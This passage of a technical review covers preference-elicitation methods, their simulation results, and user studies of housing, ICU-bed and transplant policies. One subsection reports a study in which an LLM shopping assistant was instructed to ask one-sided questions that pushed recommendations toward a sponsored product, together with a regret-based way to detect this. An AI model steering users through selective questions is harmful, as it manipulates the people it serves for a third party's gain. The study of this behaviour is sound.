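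In *Robust decision-dependent information discovery is harder than robust optimization*, Chen, German and colleagues (2026) found a different source of difficulty in a related problem. A decision maker must choose some items from a list at the lowest worst-case cost, and can first observe the true costs of a limited number of them. The uncertain costs share a budget, so they can't all be high at once. Working out how much a given set of observations helps is easy whenever the ordinary problem is easy, but choosing which costs to observe is NP-complete even if the decision maker has to pick only two items. Without observations, the robust problem would be easy in that case, since a list of 100 items has just 4,950 pairs.

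Choosing a single item is easy if the rule on which costs can be observed together is simple. Choosing any fixed number of items is also easy when every cost can rise by the same amount. Chen, German and colleagues also describe later exact methods for this kind of problem, including a compact mixed-integer program that can solve larger cases than before. The hardness results concern the worst cases, so they don't rule out good solutions to problems of practical size.

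### What planned questionnaires secured in simulations

Vayanos and colleagues tested their offline method on randomly generated options, where each weight could range from −1 to 1. They used seven combinations of the number of options, the number of attributes and the size of people's errors. As a baseline, they drew 50 random sets of questions of each length. They found no earlier method for planning a whole set of comparisons under these rules.

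Guaranteed utility again runs from 0 (no questions) to 1 (weights fully known), so "A or C?" would score 1 in the housing example and the other two questions would score 0. The averages for max-min utility were:

| Number of questions | Planned questions | Random questions | Time to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 35 seconds |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 28 minutes |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 31 minutes |
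| 5 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 49 minutes |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 96 minutes |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 135 minutes |
| Average for 1 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 62 minutes |

A single planned question secured more on average than ten random ones. The next nine planned questions together added only 0.16, and the second made no difference at two decimal places. The planning times are acceptable for a questionnaire that an analyst prepares once. Checking every possible set of three questions, at about a second per set, would have taken about 2.3 billion seconds, or 73 years.

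Random questions are a weak baseline, since an experienced analyst would probably avoid the least informative comparisons. The measure also favours the planned questions, because the method selects them for their worst-case guarantee. A score of 0.78 means that ten questions closed 78% of the gap between two guarantees. Neither guarantee is positive, because the starting set includes the vector of zeros, so the score doesn't show that the recommended option is good.

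For min-max regret, the average worst-case regret was 0.51 with planned questions and 0.66 with random ones, where 1 is again the level with no questions. Planning took about 26 minutes on average, on smaller problems than those used for max-min utility. The paper's claim that its offline method halves worst-case regret is right compared with asking no questions, but the reduction compared with random questions is about 23%.

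Nearly all these results come from the greedy method, so the best possible questionnaires could secure more. To test the exact methods, Vayanos and colleagues planned questionnaires for max-min utility with ten attributes and no mistaken answers, allowing up to three hours for each. The times in seconds were:

| Options | Questions | Full program | With one order allowed | With one order and added patterns |
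|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 4 | 623 | 2.45 | 5.48 |
| 5 | 6 | 6,095 | 76.2 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 8 | Over 3 hours | 1,148 | 40.9 |
| 5 | 10 | Over 3 hours | 5,082 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.66 | 2.61 | 5.54 |
| 10 | 4 | Over 3 hours | 1,142 | 6,054 |
| 20 | 2 | 334 | 203 | 338 |

Vayanos and colleagues report that allowing one order and adding patterns as needed makes the calculation 135 times faster on average. That average covers the five problems that the full program could solve, and almost all of the gain comes from two of them, which had five options and four or six questions. In the other three, the combined method was slightly slower than the full program. With ten options and four questions, adding patterns took about five times as long as allowing one order alone. No exact method finished within three hours for ten options and six questions, or for twenty options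 and four questions.

The greedy method took 162 seconds to plan ten questions about twenty options. Its average shortfall from the best questionnaire was 2%, but that average covers only the eight problems in the table, where the best questionnaire is known. Five of them had no shortfall. The largest was 11%, for four questions about ten options, where the greedy questions scored 0.783 and the best questions 0.879. The greedy method needed eight questions to reach 0.879, so planning the questions together halved the length of the questionnaire. Planning them together took 19 minutes instead of 6 seconds, which seems reasonable when people will answer only a few questions.

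## Choosing questions one at a time

Choosing each question after seeing the earlier answers can take fewer questions, because a questionnaire fixed in advance has to allow for answers that the person will never give. Suppose a city has 16 programmes scored on two attributes, and each is the best one on its own stretch of w. A fixed questionnaire needs a question for each of the 15 boundaries between stretches to be sure of finding the best programme. An analyst who chooses questions one at a time can start with the middle boundary and rule out half the remaining programmes with each answer, so four questions are enough.

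### The loop and when to stop

Boutilier and colleagues describe online elicitation under min-max regret as a loop:

1. Find the option with the smallest max regret over the current weight set.
2. If its max regret is below a chosen tolerance, recommend it and stop.
3. Otherwise, choose a question and ask it.
4. Add the answer to the weight set as a new inequality and return to step 1.

Correct answers never raise max regret, so the person can stop at any point and still get a recommendation with a known limit on the loss. If the tolerance is zero, the analyst keeps asking until one option is provably the best. The analyst can also stop once another question would take more of the person's effort than the likely improvement is worth.

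The loop also works with max-min utility, but that rule has no natural stopping point. A guaranteed utility of 52.1 doesn't show whether the city could do better with another programme. The analyst can set the number of questions beforehand, or calculate max regret solely to decide when to stop.

Step 3 is the difficult one because the ideal question depends on which questions will follow it. Planning several questions ahead for every possible answer is feasible only for very small problems, so practical methods use simpler rules. Some choose questions that shrink the weight set as fast as possible, while others choose the question that matters most to the decision.

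### Shrinking the weight set

The simplest rule, *halving the largest gap*, suits problems in which every unknown value has its own upper and lower limits. The analyst finds the value with the widest range and asks whether it lies above the midpoint, so either answer halves the range. Boutilier and colleagues call this question a bound query. People can answer it by choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes.

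In the housing example, w is the only unknown. Suppose its true value is 0.3:

| Question | Answer | Remaining w | Smallest max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is w above 0.5? | No | 0 to 0.5 | 17.5 (C) |
| Is w above 0.25? | Yes | 0.25 to 0.5 | 6.25 (A) |
| Is w above 0.375? | No | 0.25 to 0.375 | 5.6 (C) |
| Is w above 0.3125? | No | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0 (C) |

The city doesn't have to think about w directly. To find out whether w is above 0.25, for example, the analyst can ask it to choose between a programme scoring 60 and 40 and one scoring 30 and 50.

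Before asking any questions, we can calculate how low this rule is guaranteed to bring max regret. Suppose ten attributes each contribute one unknown value with a range of 100 points. Max regret can't exceed the sum of the ranges, which is 1,000. Every ten questions halve all the ranges and therefore the sum, so after 70 questions the smallest max regret is below 8 points. Boutilier and colleagues show that for some problems no faster reduction is possible.

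Comparisons between whole options restrict several weights together, so the weight set is no longer a box with a separate range for each weight. Olivier Toubia and colleagues developed *polyhedral methods* for this case in 2003 and 2004. They worked on conjoint analysis, a type of market research survey in which people judge products described by their features. The analyst picks each question to cut the weight set down as much as possible. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, spell out the steps of one method of this kind:

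1. Find the *analytic centre* of the weight set, a point that stays well inside all the inequalities. (It maximises the sum of the logarithms of the distances to spare.)
2. Find the direction in which the set seems to stretch furthest from that centre.
3. Construct two options that differ along this direction and have equal utility at the centre.
4. Ask which one the person prefers, and discard the weights that disagree.

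The cut passes through the centre of the set, so either answer removes a substantial part of it. When the set is a box, this method amounts to halving the largest gap.

The method of Bertsimas and O'Hair, with its cap on wrong answers, also chooses questions that shrink the set, but it recommends the option with the highest worst-case utility. It therefore considers the worst case only when making the recommendation, and it chooses questions without considering which options are available. Toubia and colleagues instead recommend the option that is best at the analytic centre. In 2019, Denis Sauré and Juan Pablo Vielma introduced an *ellipsoidal method*, which replaces the set with a probability distribution over the weights and updates it after each answer.

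### Asking about the current choice

All these methods can produce questions about trade-offs that don't affect the decision. In the housing example, halving took four questions, but the single question "A or C?" would have been enough to decide.

The *current-solution* method is designed to find such questions. In each round, the analyst already knows the option with the smallest max regret and the rival that could beat it by the most. With bound queries, the analyst considers only the unknown values that affect these two options, picks the one with the widest range and asks whether it lies above or below the midpoint of that range. An answer that raises the lower limit of a value in the chosen option, or lowers the upper limit of one in the rival, usually reduces the rival's largest possible lead, while the opposite answer leaves that lead unchanged.

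With comparison queries, the analyst asks the person to choose between the two options, which are A and C on the city's full weight set. If the city prefers A, C can no longer beat it. If the city prefers C, A's max regret stays at 30 because w = 0 is still possible, but C's max regret falls from 65 to zero. In larger problems, an answer in the rival's favour doesn't always reduce the smallest max regret.

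Boutilier and colleagues proposed the comparison version but tested only bound queries. They ran 45 trials on each problem with simulated users who made no mistakes. On small random problems with ten attributes, they could also run a method that needs much more computation. It calculates the average fall in max regret for every possible midpoint question and picks the question with the largest. The current-solution method reduced regret almost as fast.

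They then used the car-rental and house-purchase problems described earlier. In the table, max regret is a percentage of the best option's utility:

| Problem | At the start | With current-solution questions | Computing time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car rental | 18% | Under 2% after 80 questions, almost zero after 160 | 83 seconds |
| House purchase | 40% | Under 5% after about 120 questions | 14 seconds |

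Stopping each calculation after five seconds made practically no difference to the results. A faster method also did well. It takes the option with the highest possible utility and the option with the highest guaranteed utility, and selects a question about the widest range in either. It needs only ordinary optimisation, takes about 0.1 seconds per question, and performed almost identically on the house problem.

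Halving the largest gap did much worse, especially on car rental, because it asked about combinations of features that no available car had. Its guarantee has limited practical value because it covers the slowest possible progress, and a method without such a guarantee progressed much faster on realistic problems.

Even so, 80 questions is far more than the ten or so that surveys usually ask. Boutilier and colleagues consider 160 questions reasonable for high-stakes decisions but too many for typical consumer choices. They report 150 unknown values in their car-rental model alongside these results, and 435 in their computing tests, so a linear utility with ten weights should need far fewer questions.

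### Looking one question ahead

Another approach is to calculate what each possible question would achieve if it were the last, and ask the best one. Wang and Boutilier tested three ways of rating questions. In their problems, each option is a gamble whose known probabilities act as its attribute scores, and the utilities of the outcomes are unknown.

The analyst asks whether the utility of one outcome is above some level l. As l rises, max regret after "yes" falls or stays level and max regret after "no" rises or stays level, because "yes" becomes more informative and "no" less so. Plotted against l, both regrets form straight segments, so a computer can find the best l for each outcome exactly.

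The three scores differ in how they combine the two answers. "B or C?" in the housing example, which cuts the smallest max regret from 30 to either zero or 27, illustrates them:

- The *worst-case* score is the question's worth as defined earlier, which is 3 points.
- The *average* score gives both answers equal weight, which gives 16.5.
- The *expected* score weights the answers by their probabilities. If every w is equally likely, "B" has a probability of 0.4 and the score is 13.8.

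In the smaller of two bidding problems, an agent chose among three bid levels for each of three goods, which gave 27 options and 8 outcomes. Wang and Boutilier ran 40 trials, with utilities between 0 and 1. The worst-case score failed badly because in every trial, after at most five questions, each remaining question had an answer that would not reduce max regret. All the scores were then zero, and the method stopped with an average max regret of 0.8.

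The average score had a different fault. It sometimes selected a level at the edge of the possible range, where only one answer could occur and so gave no information. Max regret was still 0.18 after 40 questions. The expected score avoids both faults, because at least one answer to the question it selects will reduce max regret whenever max regret is above zero. It brought max regret below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 within 40. It also did best on a problem with four goods, 81 options and 16 outcomes, and easily beat random questions in a travel-planning problem with 20 flights and 64 outcomes.

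The recommendations were much better than their guarantees suggested. With the expected score, the actual loss fell below 0.1 after five questions, but the guaranteed loss took up to 20 questions to reach the same level. Much of the questioning therefore served to prove that a choice already found was good, and someone who doesn't need that proof could often stop earlier.

Using probabilities to choose questions doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the calculation of max regret doesn't depend on them. If the assumed distribution is wrong, the analyst may ask more questions than necessary. A good distribution helps a great deal. In a version of the travel problem where most users had similar tastes, choosing questions with a rough description of those tastes brought the actual loss to zero within four questions in every run.

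Vayanos and colleagues apply one-step look-ahead to comparisons between options. After each answer, the analyst recalculates the value of every possible comparison and asks the one with the highest value. The error budget grows with the number of answers. The whole calculation takes under a second.

Wang and Boutilier used the same worst-case score, and it stalled. It works better here, possibly because each comparison restricts many weights, while a bound query restricts only one utility. When every question has a worst-case score of zero, though, an analyst could use the expected score to break the tie.

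### How the methods compared in simulations

Vayanos and colleagues compared their online method with random questions and four earlier methods on randomly generated problems, with and without mistaken answers. They simulated 50 people for each problem. The table shows the max-min version's results after ten questions, averaged over the problems. Guaranteed utility uses the same 0-to-1 scale as in the offline tests. True rank is the recommended option's place in the person's real order of preference, where 1 is best.

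| Method | Guaranteed utility, worst of 50 people | Guaranteed utility, average | True rank, worst of 50 people | True rank, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step look-ahead | 0.91 | 0.94 | 13.9 | 4.32 |
| Random questions | 0.54 | 0.70 | 25.4 | 7.05 |
| Polyhedral | 0.25 | 0.64 | 28.4 | 6.71 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral | 0.28 | 0.66 | 27.3 | 5.73 |
| Bertsimas and O'Hair | 0.40 | 0.59 | 29.9 | 7.82 |
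| Ellipsoidal | 0.50 | 0.73 | 19.4 | 4.00 |

One-step look-ahead had a large lead in guaranteed utility, the quantity it maximises. Its lead in average true rank was smaller and held only after two to nine questions. The ellipsoidal method was slightly ahead after one question and after ten, when its average rank was 4.00 against 4.32 for look-ahead. For the person each method served worst, look-ahead was clearly better, with a rank of about 14 against 19.

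The earlier methods' low guarantees may be partly due to how they choose a recommendation, and not only to their questions. The polyhedral method's worst guarantee fell from 0.35 after one question to 0.15 after five. If the analyst always recommended the option with the highest guarantee and nobody made mistakes, more answers could never lower that guarantee. A growing error budget could lower it, but there was no such fall with random questions. The simulations probably paired the polyhedral questions with that method's own recommendation, the option that is best at the centre of the set. An analyst could instead ask polyhedral questions and then recommend by max-min utility, but the table doesn't show results for that combination.

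The guarantee of 0.91 can't be compared directly with the 0.78 for ten questions planned in advance, because the 0.78 holds for every possible pattern of answers, while the 0.91 is the lowest among 50 simulated people, who may never have given the least helpful answers. With a single question there are no earlier answers to adapt to, and both methods scored 0.62.

For min-max regret, Vayanos and colleagues used smaller problems and averaged the results over all numbers of questions. Lower normalised regret is again better:

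| Method | Guaranteed regret, worst of 50 people | Guaranteed regret, average | True rank, worst of 50 people | True rank, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step look-ahead | 0.38 | 0.31 | 4.37 | 1.72 |
| Random questions | 0.77 | 0.54 | 7.74 | 2.56 |
| Polyhedral | 0.82 | 0.59 | 8.04 | 2.65 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral | 0.83 | 0.62 | 8.33 | 2.66 |
| Bertsimas and O'Hair | 0.72 | 0.53 | 7.69 | 2.74 |
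| Ellipsoidal | 0.58 | 0.41 | 5.57 | 1.95 |

Here look-ahead did best on every measure, including average rank, with the ellipsoidal method second throughout.

### Learning the weights or learning enough to choose

The ellipsoidal method's good average rank suggests that learning the weights well can also lead to good choices. Whether the method is worth the extra questions depends on how the analyst will use the answers.

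Choosing an option can require far less information than learning the weights. A comparison has at most three answers, so Q questions can distinguish at most 3^Q cases. Three questions could in principle identify the best of 25 options, however many attributes they have. Learning the weights of six attributes to the accuracy that Zilberstein and colleagues wanted means telling apart millions of weight vectors, which takes at least 13 questions. They prove that the number of questions needed to learn the weights grows at least in proportion to the number of attributes times the logarithm of the accuracy.

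But they object that a regret bound for one set of options doesn't generally hold for another. Suppose the city has said it prefers A to C, so w is at least 6/19 and A's max regret is zero. If programme D, which scores 0 for effectiveness and 100 for fairness, then becomes available, A's max regret rises to 16.3 points. The city has to answer another question or accept that possible loss.

One question is enough to settle today's choice, but knowing w accurately would protect the city against such changes. Six halving questions would narrow w to a range 1/64 wide. An analyst who then used the midpoint would lose at most about 1.6 points on any list of programmes scored from 0 to 100.

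This matters for Zilberstein and colleagues because they want to design new rules for allocating donated hearts, and the achievable results change with the patients, the supply of hearts and medical practice. It matters less for a city choosing once from a fixed list. The objection applies only to the bound. The inequalities from earlier answers remain valid for any new list, so an analyst using min-max regret can recalculate and continue from there.

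Zilberstein and colleagues developed a method that starts with the cutting-plane steps described above and then switches to a search called *sieving*. Among all options whose scores form a vector of length 1, a person's favourite is the one that points in the same direction as their weights, so finding the favourite reveals the weights. The analyst lists many such options, asks the person to sort a small random sample and uses the resulting order to eliminate many of the others without asking about them. Sieving has a limit on the expected number of questions, which the cutting-plane method lacks.

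They tested the hybrid on 20 random weight vectors with six attributes. The target was an estimate within a set distance of the true weights, with both vectors scaled to length 1. Choosing questions at random didn't reach the target within 250 questions. Sieving alone needed more than 100 for the stricter targets, and the cutting-plane method needed up to about 50. The hybrid needed fewer questions than sieving, the cutting-plane method or a minimax regret method, and about as many as a 2024 method that searches one attribute at a time.

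Minimax regret is not usually used to recover the weights, so this test isn't evidence that it is slow at finding a good choice. To make the comparison possible, Zilberstein and colleagues applied regret to the set of all options of length 1. On that set, max regret equals half the square of the largest possible error in the weights. When the best option has a utility of 1, a target error of 0.05 therefore requires reducing max regret to 0.00125. An adviser with a fixed list of options would normally stop long before that. The test also didn't measure how good a choice each method would have made from a given list after, say, ten questions.

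With noisy answers, the hybrid's advantage was clearer. The simulated people misjudged the difference between two options by a random amount of up to 0.1. The hybrid and the cutting-plane method kept the error in the weights below 0.35, and the hybrid's error was 30% smaller than that of the 2024 method. Although 0.35 is seven times the target of 0.05, choosing by weights with that error would lose only about 6% of the best utility on the set of all options of length 1, so fairly inaccurate weights can still lead to a good choice.

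### Online methods that expect mistakes

Choosing questions one at a time can make mistakes harder to notice. Boutilier and colleagues ask only questions for which either answer is consistent with everything the person has said before, so a wrong answer never contradicts the earlier ones. The questioning can then end with a max regret of zero for the wrong option. An error budget guards against this, but it leaves a larger weight set and requires more questions.

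Bayesian methods treat every answer as evidence that could be wrong. The analyst starts with a probability distribution over the weights, updates it after each answer and then asks the question that seems most informative. The chance of a mistake affects whether a question is worth asking. Suppose every w is equally likely, and the city answers "A or C?" wrongly one time in five, whatever its true w. If it says "C", the mean of w falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. This is just above 6/19, so A still has the higher expected utility, and the question can't change the recommendation. With one wrong answer in ten, the mean would fall to about 0.25 and the choice would switch to C.

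Zilberstein and colleagues note that the performance of Bayesian methods depends on the starting distribution, the model of mistakes and the approximations used in updating. The calculations can also be slow, and they usually produce probabilities without a worst-case guarantee.

For choices such as routes, where even generating two good options to compare can take a long time, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, developed a faster method that tolerates mistakes. They assume that a person chooses x over y with probability

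1 / (1 + e^(u·y − u·x))

so mistakes are common when the two utilities are close and rare when they are far apart. After each answer, they look for the weights that make all the answers so far most probable. No answer excludes any weights completely, so contradictions can't leave the analyst with an empty set.

The method prepares 10,000 random solutions in advance so that it doesn't have to solve a hard problem for every question. These solutions don't have to satisfy all the constraints, as long as a person can still compare them. The method keeps 25 different estimates of the weights and scores each solution by its average estimated utility and by how much the estimates disagree. The score emphasises disagreement in early questions and shifts towards utility in later ones. For routes, the method also groups similar solutions and picks the two to compare from different groups. Without this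 step, 98% of the pairs came from the same group, and the average loss after training rose from 0.5% to 13.5%.

They simulated 20 users, who answered 100 noisy questions each. The loss in this table is the actual loss relative to the best solution, not a worst-case bound:

| Problem | Method | Average loss | Questions to reach a 10% loss | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer configuration | Defresne and colleagues | 2.2% | 50 | 80% |
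| Computer configuration | Set-wise max-margin | 4.9% | 62 | 75% |
| Computer configuration | Choice Perceptron | 6.6% | 51 | 55% |
| Routes with 10 stops | Defresne and colleagues | 0.5% | 20 | 100% |
| Routes with 10 stops | Choice Perceptron | 2.7% | 66 | 75% |

The speed difference was larger still. For routes with 20 stops, the new method chose a question in 0.004 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for the Choice Perceptron, an earlier method that solves two optimisation problems per question. With 100 stops, the new method took 0.05 seconds, while the Choice Perceptron exceeded the 300-second limit.

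Defresne and colleagues trained the weights on 50 sets of stops and tested them on 10 new ones, so this is another case where the analyst needs the weights themselves. They criticise regret methods as slow and unable to handle mistakes, but they didn't test any, and regret methods with an error budget can handle mistakes. Their method gives no limit on the possible loss, so a user can't tell from its output when to stop.

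### Steering the choice through the question

Whoever picks the questions can influence the result even if every answer is honest. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with a simulated shopping assistant built on language models. The assistant asked one question about two products with three attributes, and a separate model, which wasn't told which product was sponsored, made the recommendation. When Li instructed the assistant to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the share of recommendations for the sponsored product rose from 40% to 70% across 40 cases. A milder instruction that only mentioned the commercial interest had no effect.

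A regret bound can help detect such steering, because a question that avoids an important trade-off leaves the weights on that trade-off uncertain. The bound for the recommended product was within the tolerance of 0.05 in 34 of the 40 cases after neutral questions, but in only 16 after steered ones. Good products were worth roughly 0.5 to 0.8 on the same scale. In the other 24 steered cases, Li had the assistant ask a second, neutral question. The average loss then fell to 0.0008, the same as when the neutral question came first.

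## Tests with people and with real policy data

Researchers program simulated people to have definite weights and to value options by a weighted sum. Real people may not have definite weights or use a weighted sum, and they may quit before answering every question. Researchers have checked some of these assumptions using records of homeless people and by asking people about hospital rules, apartments and the goals of organ transplantation.

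### Housing policies for Los Angeles

Vayanos and colleagues applied their online method to the problem that prompted their work, choosing a policy for allocating housing in Los Angeles. The officials they talked to agreed that the existing system was inadequate. For example, Black people returned to homelessness under it at almost twice the rate of White people.

Vayanos and colleagues used records of 22,165 people to estimate the results of 25 candidate policies, and scored each policy on 17 attributes covering efficiency, fairness and ease of interpretation. They then simulated officials who answered questions chosen to reduce worst-case regret. When the officials made no mistakes, seven questions were always enough to find the best policy. When they made mistakes, the recommended policy still ranked sixth or better.

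Seven questions is close to the minimum. Four definite answers can distinguish only 16 cases, so if any of the 25 policies could be the best, an analyst needs at least five questions. There are 300 possible comparisons between pairs of policies, so choosing the right ones matters. But this particular list of policies may also have made the task easier, because if a few policies are best for most weights, the analyst has fewer serious candidates to separate.

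The result with mistakes is harder to interpret, because a rank doesn't show how much utility the official loses. The sixth-best policy could be almost as good as the best one or much worse.

The test shows that the method can cope with realistic scores, which tend to be related to one another in ways that random scores are not. No policy-maker answered any of the questions, so the test doesn't show whether officials could answer them or whether a weighted sum describes their values. The method also treats the scores as exact, although they are estimates of the effects of policies that nobody had tried.

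### When the error budget is wrong

The error budget Γ will often be too small or too large. The earlier example of three housing programmes shows the effect under min-max regret. Suppose the city's true w is 0.25, so programme C is worth 6.25 points more than A, but an official asked to choose between them mistakenly picks A.

| Error budget Γ | Remaining w | Choice | Stated max regret | Actual loss |
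|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.316 to 1 | A | 0 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 0.284 to 1 | A | 3 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 0.211 to 1 | A | 10 | 6.25 |
| 30 | 0 to 1 | A | 30 | 6.25 |

The choice is the same with all four budgets, but the guarantee is false with the two smaller ones because they exclude the true w. The guarantee is true with budgets of 10 and 30, but with 30 the analyst learns nothing from the answer. An analyst who stops only when max regret falls below a tolerance would therefore stop too early with a small budget and might never stop with a large one.

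Under max-min utility, a budget above about 9.6 also switches the choice from A to B, for the reason given earlier. At the true w, the switch loses the city another 2.5 points.

The problem is harder with real people, because nobody can compare their answers with their true utilities. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, set the standard deviation of the errors at 0.1, slightly higher than in the earlier simulations, and the confidence level at 90%. They accepted that this might make the method too cautious. With these values, the formula given earlier gives a budget of about 0.57 for ten questions. If utilities run from 0 to 1, that allows an average error of almost 0.06 per answer. They tested only this setting, so the results don't show how much the choice of budget mattered.

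### Rules for allocating intensive-care beds

The study was about allocating critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Johnston and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. Participants imagined they were healthcare professionals in May 2020, helping a hospital decide who should get a bed when there were not enough.

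They compared policies that rank patients by age and by the number of days they have waited. Johnston and colleagues generated 25 such policies at random and simulated each one with British data from April to July 2020. On each simulated day, new patients arrived, some patients in beds recovered or died, some of those waiting died, and the policy assigned the free beds. This gave each policy a score on 16 attributes:

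- the total life-years saved
- the overall survival rate
- the survival rate in each of six age groups
- the chance of getting a bed in each of the six age groups
- two measures of inequality between the age groups, one for survival and one for access to beds.

A survey that combines attribute levels freely can include combinations of outcomes that no policy could produce. Using the results of simulated policies avoids this problem because those results can occur together.

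Each participant answered ten questions chosen by one-step look-ahead under max-min utility and ten chosen at random. About half answered the random questions first. Three short puzzles separated the two sets, to clear people's minds and to catch careless participants and automated accounts. Johnston and colleagues had computed the look-ahead questions in advance for all 29,523 possible sequences of up to nine answers, so participants didn't have to wait for questions in either set.

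They then calculated one recommendation from each set of answers and asked the participant to choose between the two policies. They used max-min utility for both recommendations, so the test compared ways of choosing questions rather than ways of choosing a policy. Each participant answered both sets of questions, which kept differences between people from distorting the comparison. Olivier Toubia and colleagues had used a similar design with 2,255 wine consumers in 2007.

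Of the 193 participants in the analysis, 155 preferred one of the two policies, and 33 more of them chose the policy from the look-ahead questions. This implies the following split:

| Final answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the policy from look-ahead questions | 94 | 48.7% |
| Preferred the policy from random questions | 61 | 31.6% |
| Indifferent, or saw the same policy twice | 38 | 19.7% |

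Johnston and colleagues describe this as a 21% advantage, the gap between 61% and 39% of the people with a preference. The 95% confidence interval for the 61% runs from about 53% to 68%, so the advantage is probably real but could be small. They report a χ² of 6.61 with p below 0.01, although that χ² gives a p just above 0.01.

The average guaranteed utility was 0.60 after look-ahead questions and 0.52 after random ones. Look-ahead questions are designed to raise guaranteed utility, so people's own choices are better evidence.

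The comparison has several weaknesses:

- *The rival method was weak.* Johnston and colleagues chose random questions because they came second in the earlier simulations. That was true of the lowest guaranteed utility, but the ellipsoidal method had recommended better-ranked options on average. Nobody has yet compared it with look-ahead in this setting.
- *The positions on the screen were uneven.* The policy from the look-ahead questions appeared on the left for 117 people and on the right for 76. Fair randomisation would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time. Johnston and colleagues found no significant effect of position (p = 0.14), but a modest effect could have escaped the test.
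- *The final choice covered only two policies.* Either one could have been far from the participant's favourite among the 25.

The quality of the answers is another concern. Johnston and colleagues recruited 250 people and excluded 57, mainly because they made repeated attempts, gave suspicious answers to the puzzles or answered too fast. The result remained significant with stricter time limits. Even so, the remaining participants averaged only 6.5 minutes, or less than 19 seconds for each of the 21 comparisons. Each comparison showed 28 figures, 14 for each policy, because the two measures of inequality did not appear on the screen.

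The pattern of answers suggests that people were not simply guessing. On the look-ahead questions, 65 participants gave the same ten answers as at least one other person, compared with about 33 expected if everyone had tossed a coin for each answer. The other 128 each had a unique pattern, which Johnston and colleagues take as a sign of varied preferences. Varied preferences would justify asking each person instead of recommending one policy to everyone, but careless answers would also make the patterns more varied.

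The participants weren't the people who would set such rules either. Although 49% said they worked in healthcare, 78% were under 40 and 82% were white.

### Regret-based questions for apartment hunters

*Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2010) tested min-max regret, which the study of hospital beds did not test. In it, 40 people used a system that helps students find rental housing. The system modelled each user's preferences with a partly known generalised additive utility and recommended apartments by min-max regret.

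The users also ranked all 100 apartments in the database, then compared the apartments the system rated highly with those at the top of their own lists. This is a more demanding check than a choice between two recommendations, because it shows how close the system came to the best apartment available. It also takes a lot of work, so Johnston and colleagues did not attempt it.

Boutilier (2009), in *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, summarises a user study with Braziunas, then under review, which was apparently this one. The questions led users to near-optimal choices with much less time and effort than searching even a small database. Users were very satisfied with the process and found minimax regret understandable and reasonably intuitive, but they accepted some types of question more readily than others.

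The summary gives no figures, so "near-optimal" could mean anything from a trivial loss to a noticeable one. Reading through 100 apartment listings is also fairly easy to improve on, and the comparison with it doesn't show whether regret-based questions did better than other well-chosen questions would have.

### How well weighted sums predict people's answers

The heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues provides a more direct test of linear utility. They questioned 26 people from academic communities about six goals for the American transplant system:

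- years of life gained per donated heart
- one-year survival among patients who don't receive a transplant
- the share of waiting patients who receive a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance that hearts travel.

Participants compared results for the whole system instead of choosing which patient should get a heart. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that questions about individual patients, like those in the kidney survey described earlier, confuse means with ends. Someone may know they want more lives saved without knowing which priority rule would achieve this.

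In one comparison, the second outcome gave 0.7 more years of life per heart and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than the first. But it had 95 fewer transplants a year, including 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either outcome or answer "too close to call".

Once the method had learned a participant's weights, the participant answered ten more questions, chosen at random. Zilberstein and colleagues then checked how often the weights predicted the answer. They also counted near misses, where the weights favoured the other outcome by no more than a given tolerance:

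| Tolerance | All answers | Without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

The 91.2% is less impressive than it looks, because answers chosen by coin toss would match about 50% of the time with no tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, a rough calculation suggests they would match at least 65% of the time, since many random pairs of outcomes differ by less than 0.1.

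Some tolerance is still justified, because the method aimed to learn the weights to within 0.05 and could wrongly order two outcomes of nearly equal utility even if the person were perfectly consistent. An error of that size can't reverse a utility difference of more than 0.1. The 6% of definite answers that still disagree at that tolerance must therefore come from mistakes in either set of answers or from preferences that a weighted sum can't express. The study can't separate these explanations because no participant answered the same question twice.

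Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether language models, which aren't limited to a weighted sum, could predict the answers better than the learned weights. For the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices in writing, the learned weights predicted 82.3% of the answers. Three language models that received the earlier answers and explanations predicted between 64.6% and 73.1%. When the models also received the learned weights, the best one reached 79.2%.

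The gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four of the 130 answers. This is no reason to replace the weighted sum with a language model, but it is only weak evidence that people's preferences are linear. A formula that allowed for interactions between goals might have done better than either.

Boutilier concluded from the experience with apartments that additive models are "not realistic", but also that the full procedure for learning a generalised additive model correctly is "overkill". This suggests that an inaccurate model can be good enough for choosing an apartment.

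A weighted sum can also fail because it leaves out what people care about. In Boutilier's example, one buyer who wants a safe car may define safety by side airbags and stability control, another by brakes and tyres. Boutilier treats the definition as unknown and adds a bonus to the utility of any car that fits it. An adviser can then ask "Do you consider this car safe?" and calculate regret over both the possible weights and the possible definitions. The adviser may find a good car without learning the whole definition, for instance if every car that could count as safe is too expensive.

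Organisations choosing a policy face the same problem when an important consequence has no score. Johnston and colleagues suggest first asking the people involved which attributes to include. No choice of weights can correct for a missing attribute, and neither max-min utility nor min-max regret accounts for one.

### How many questions people will answer

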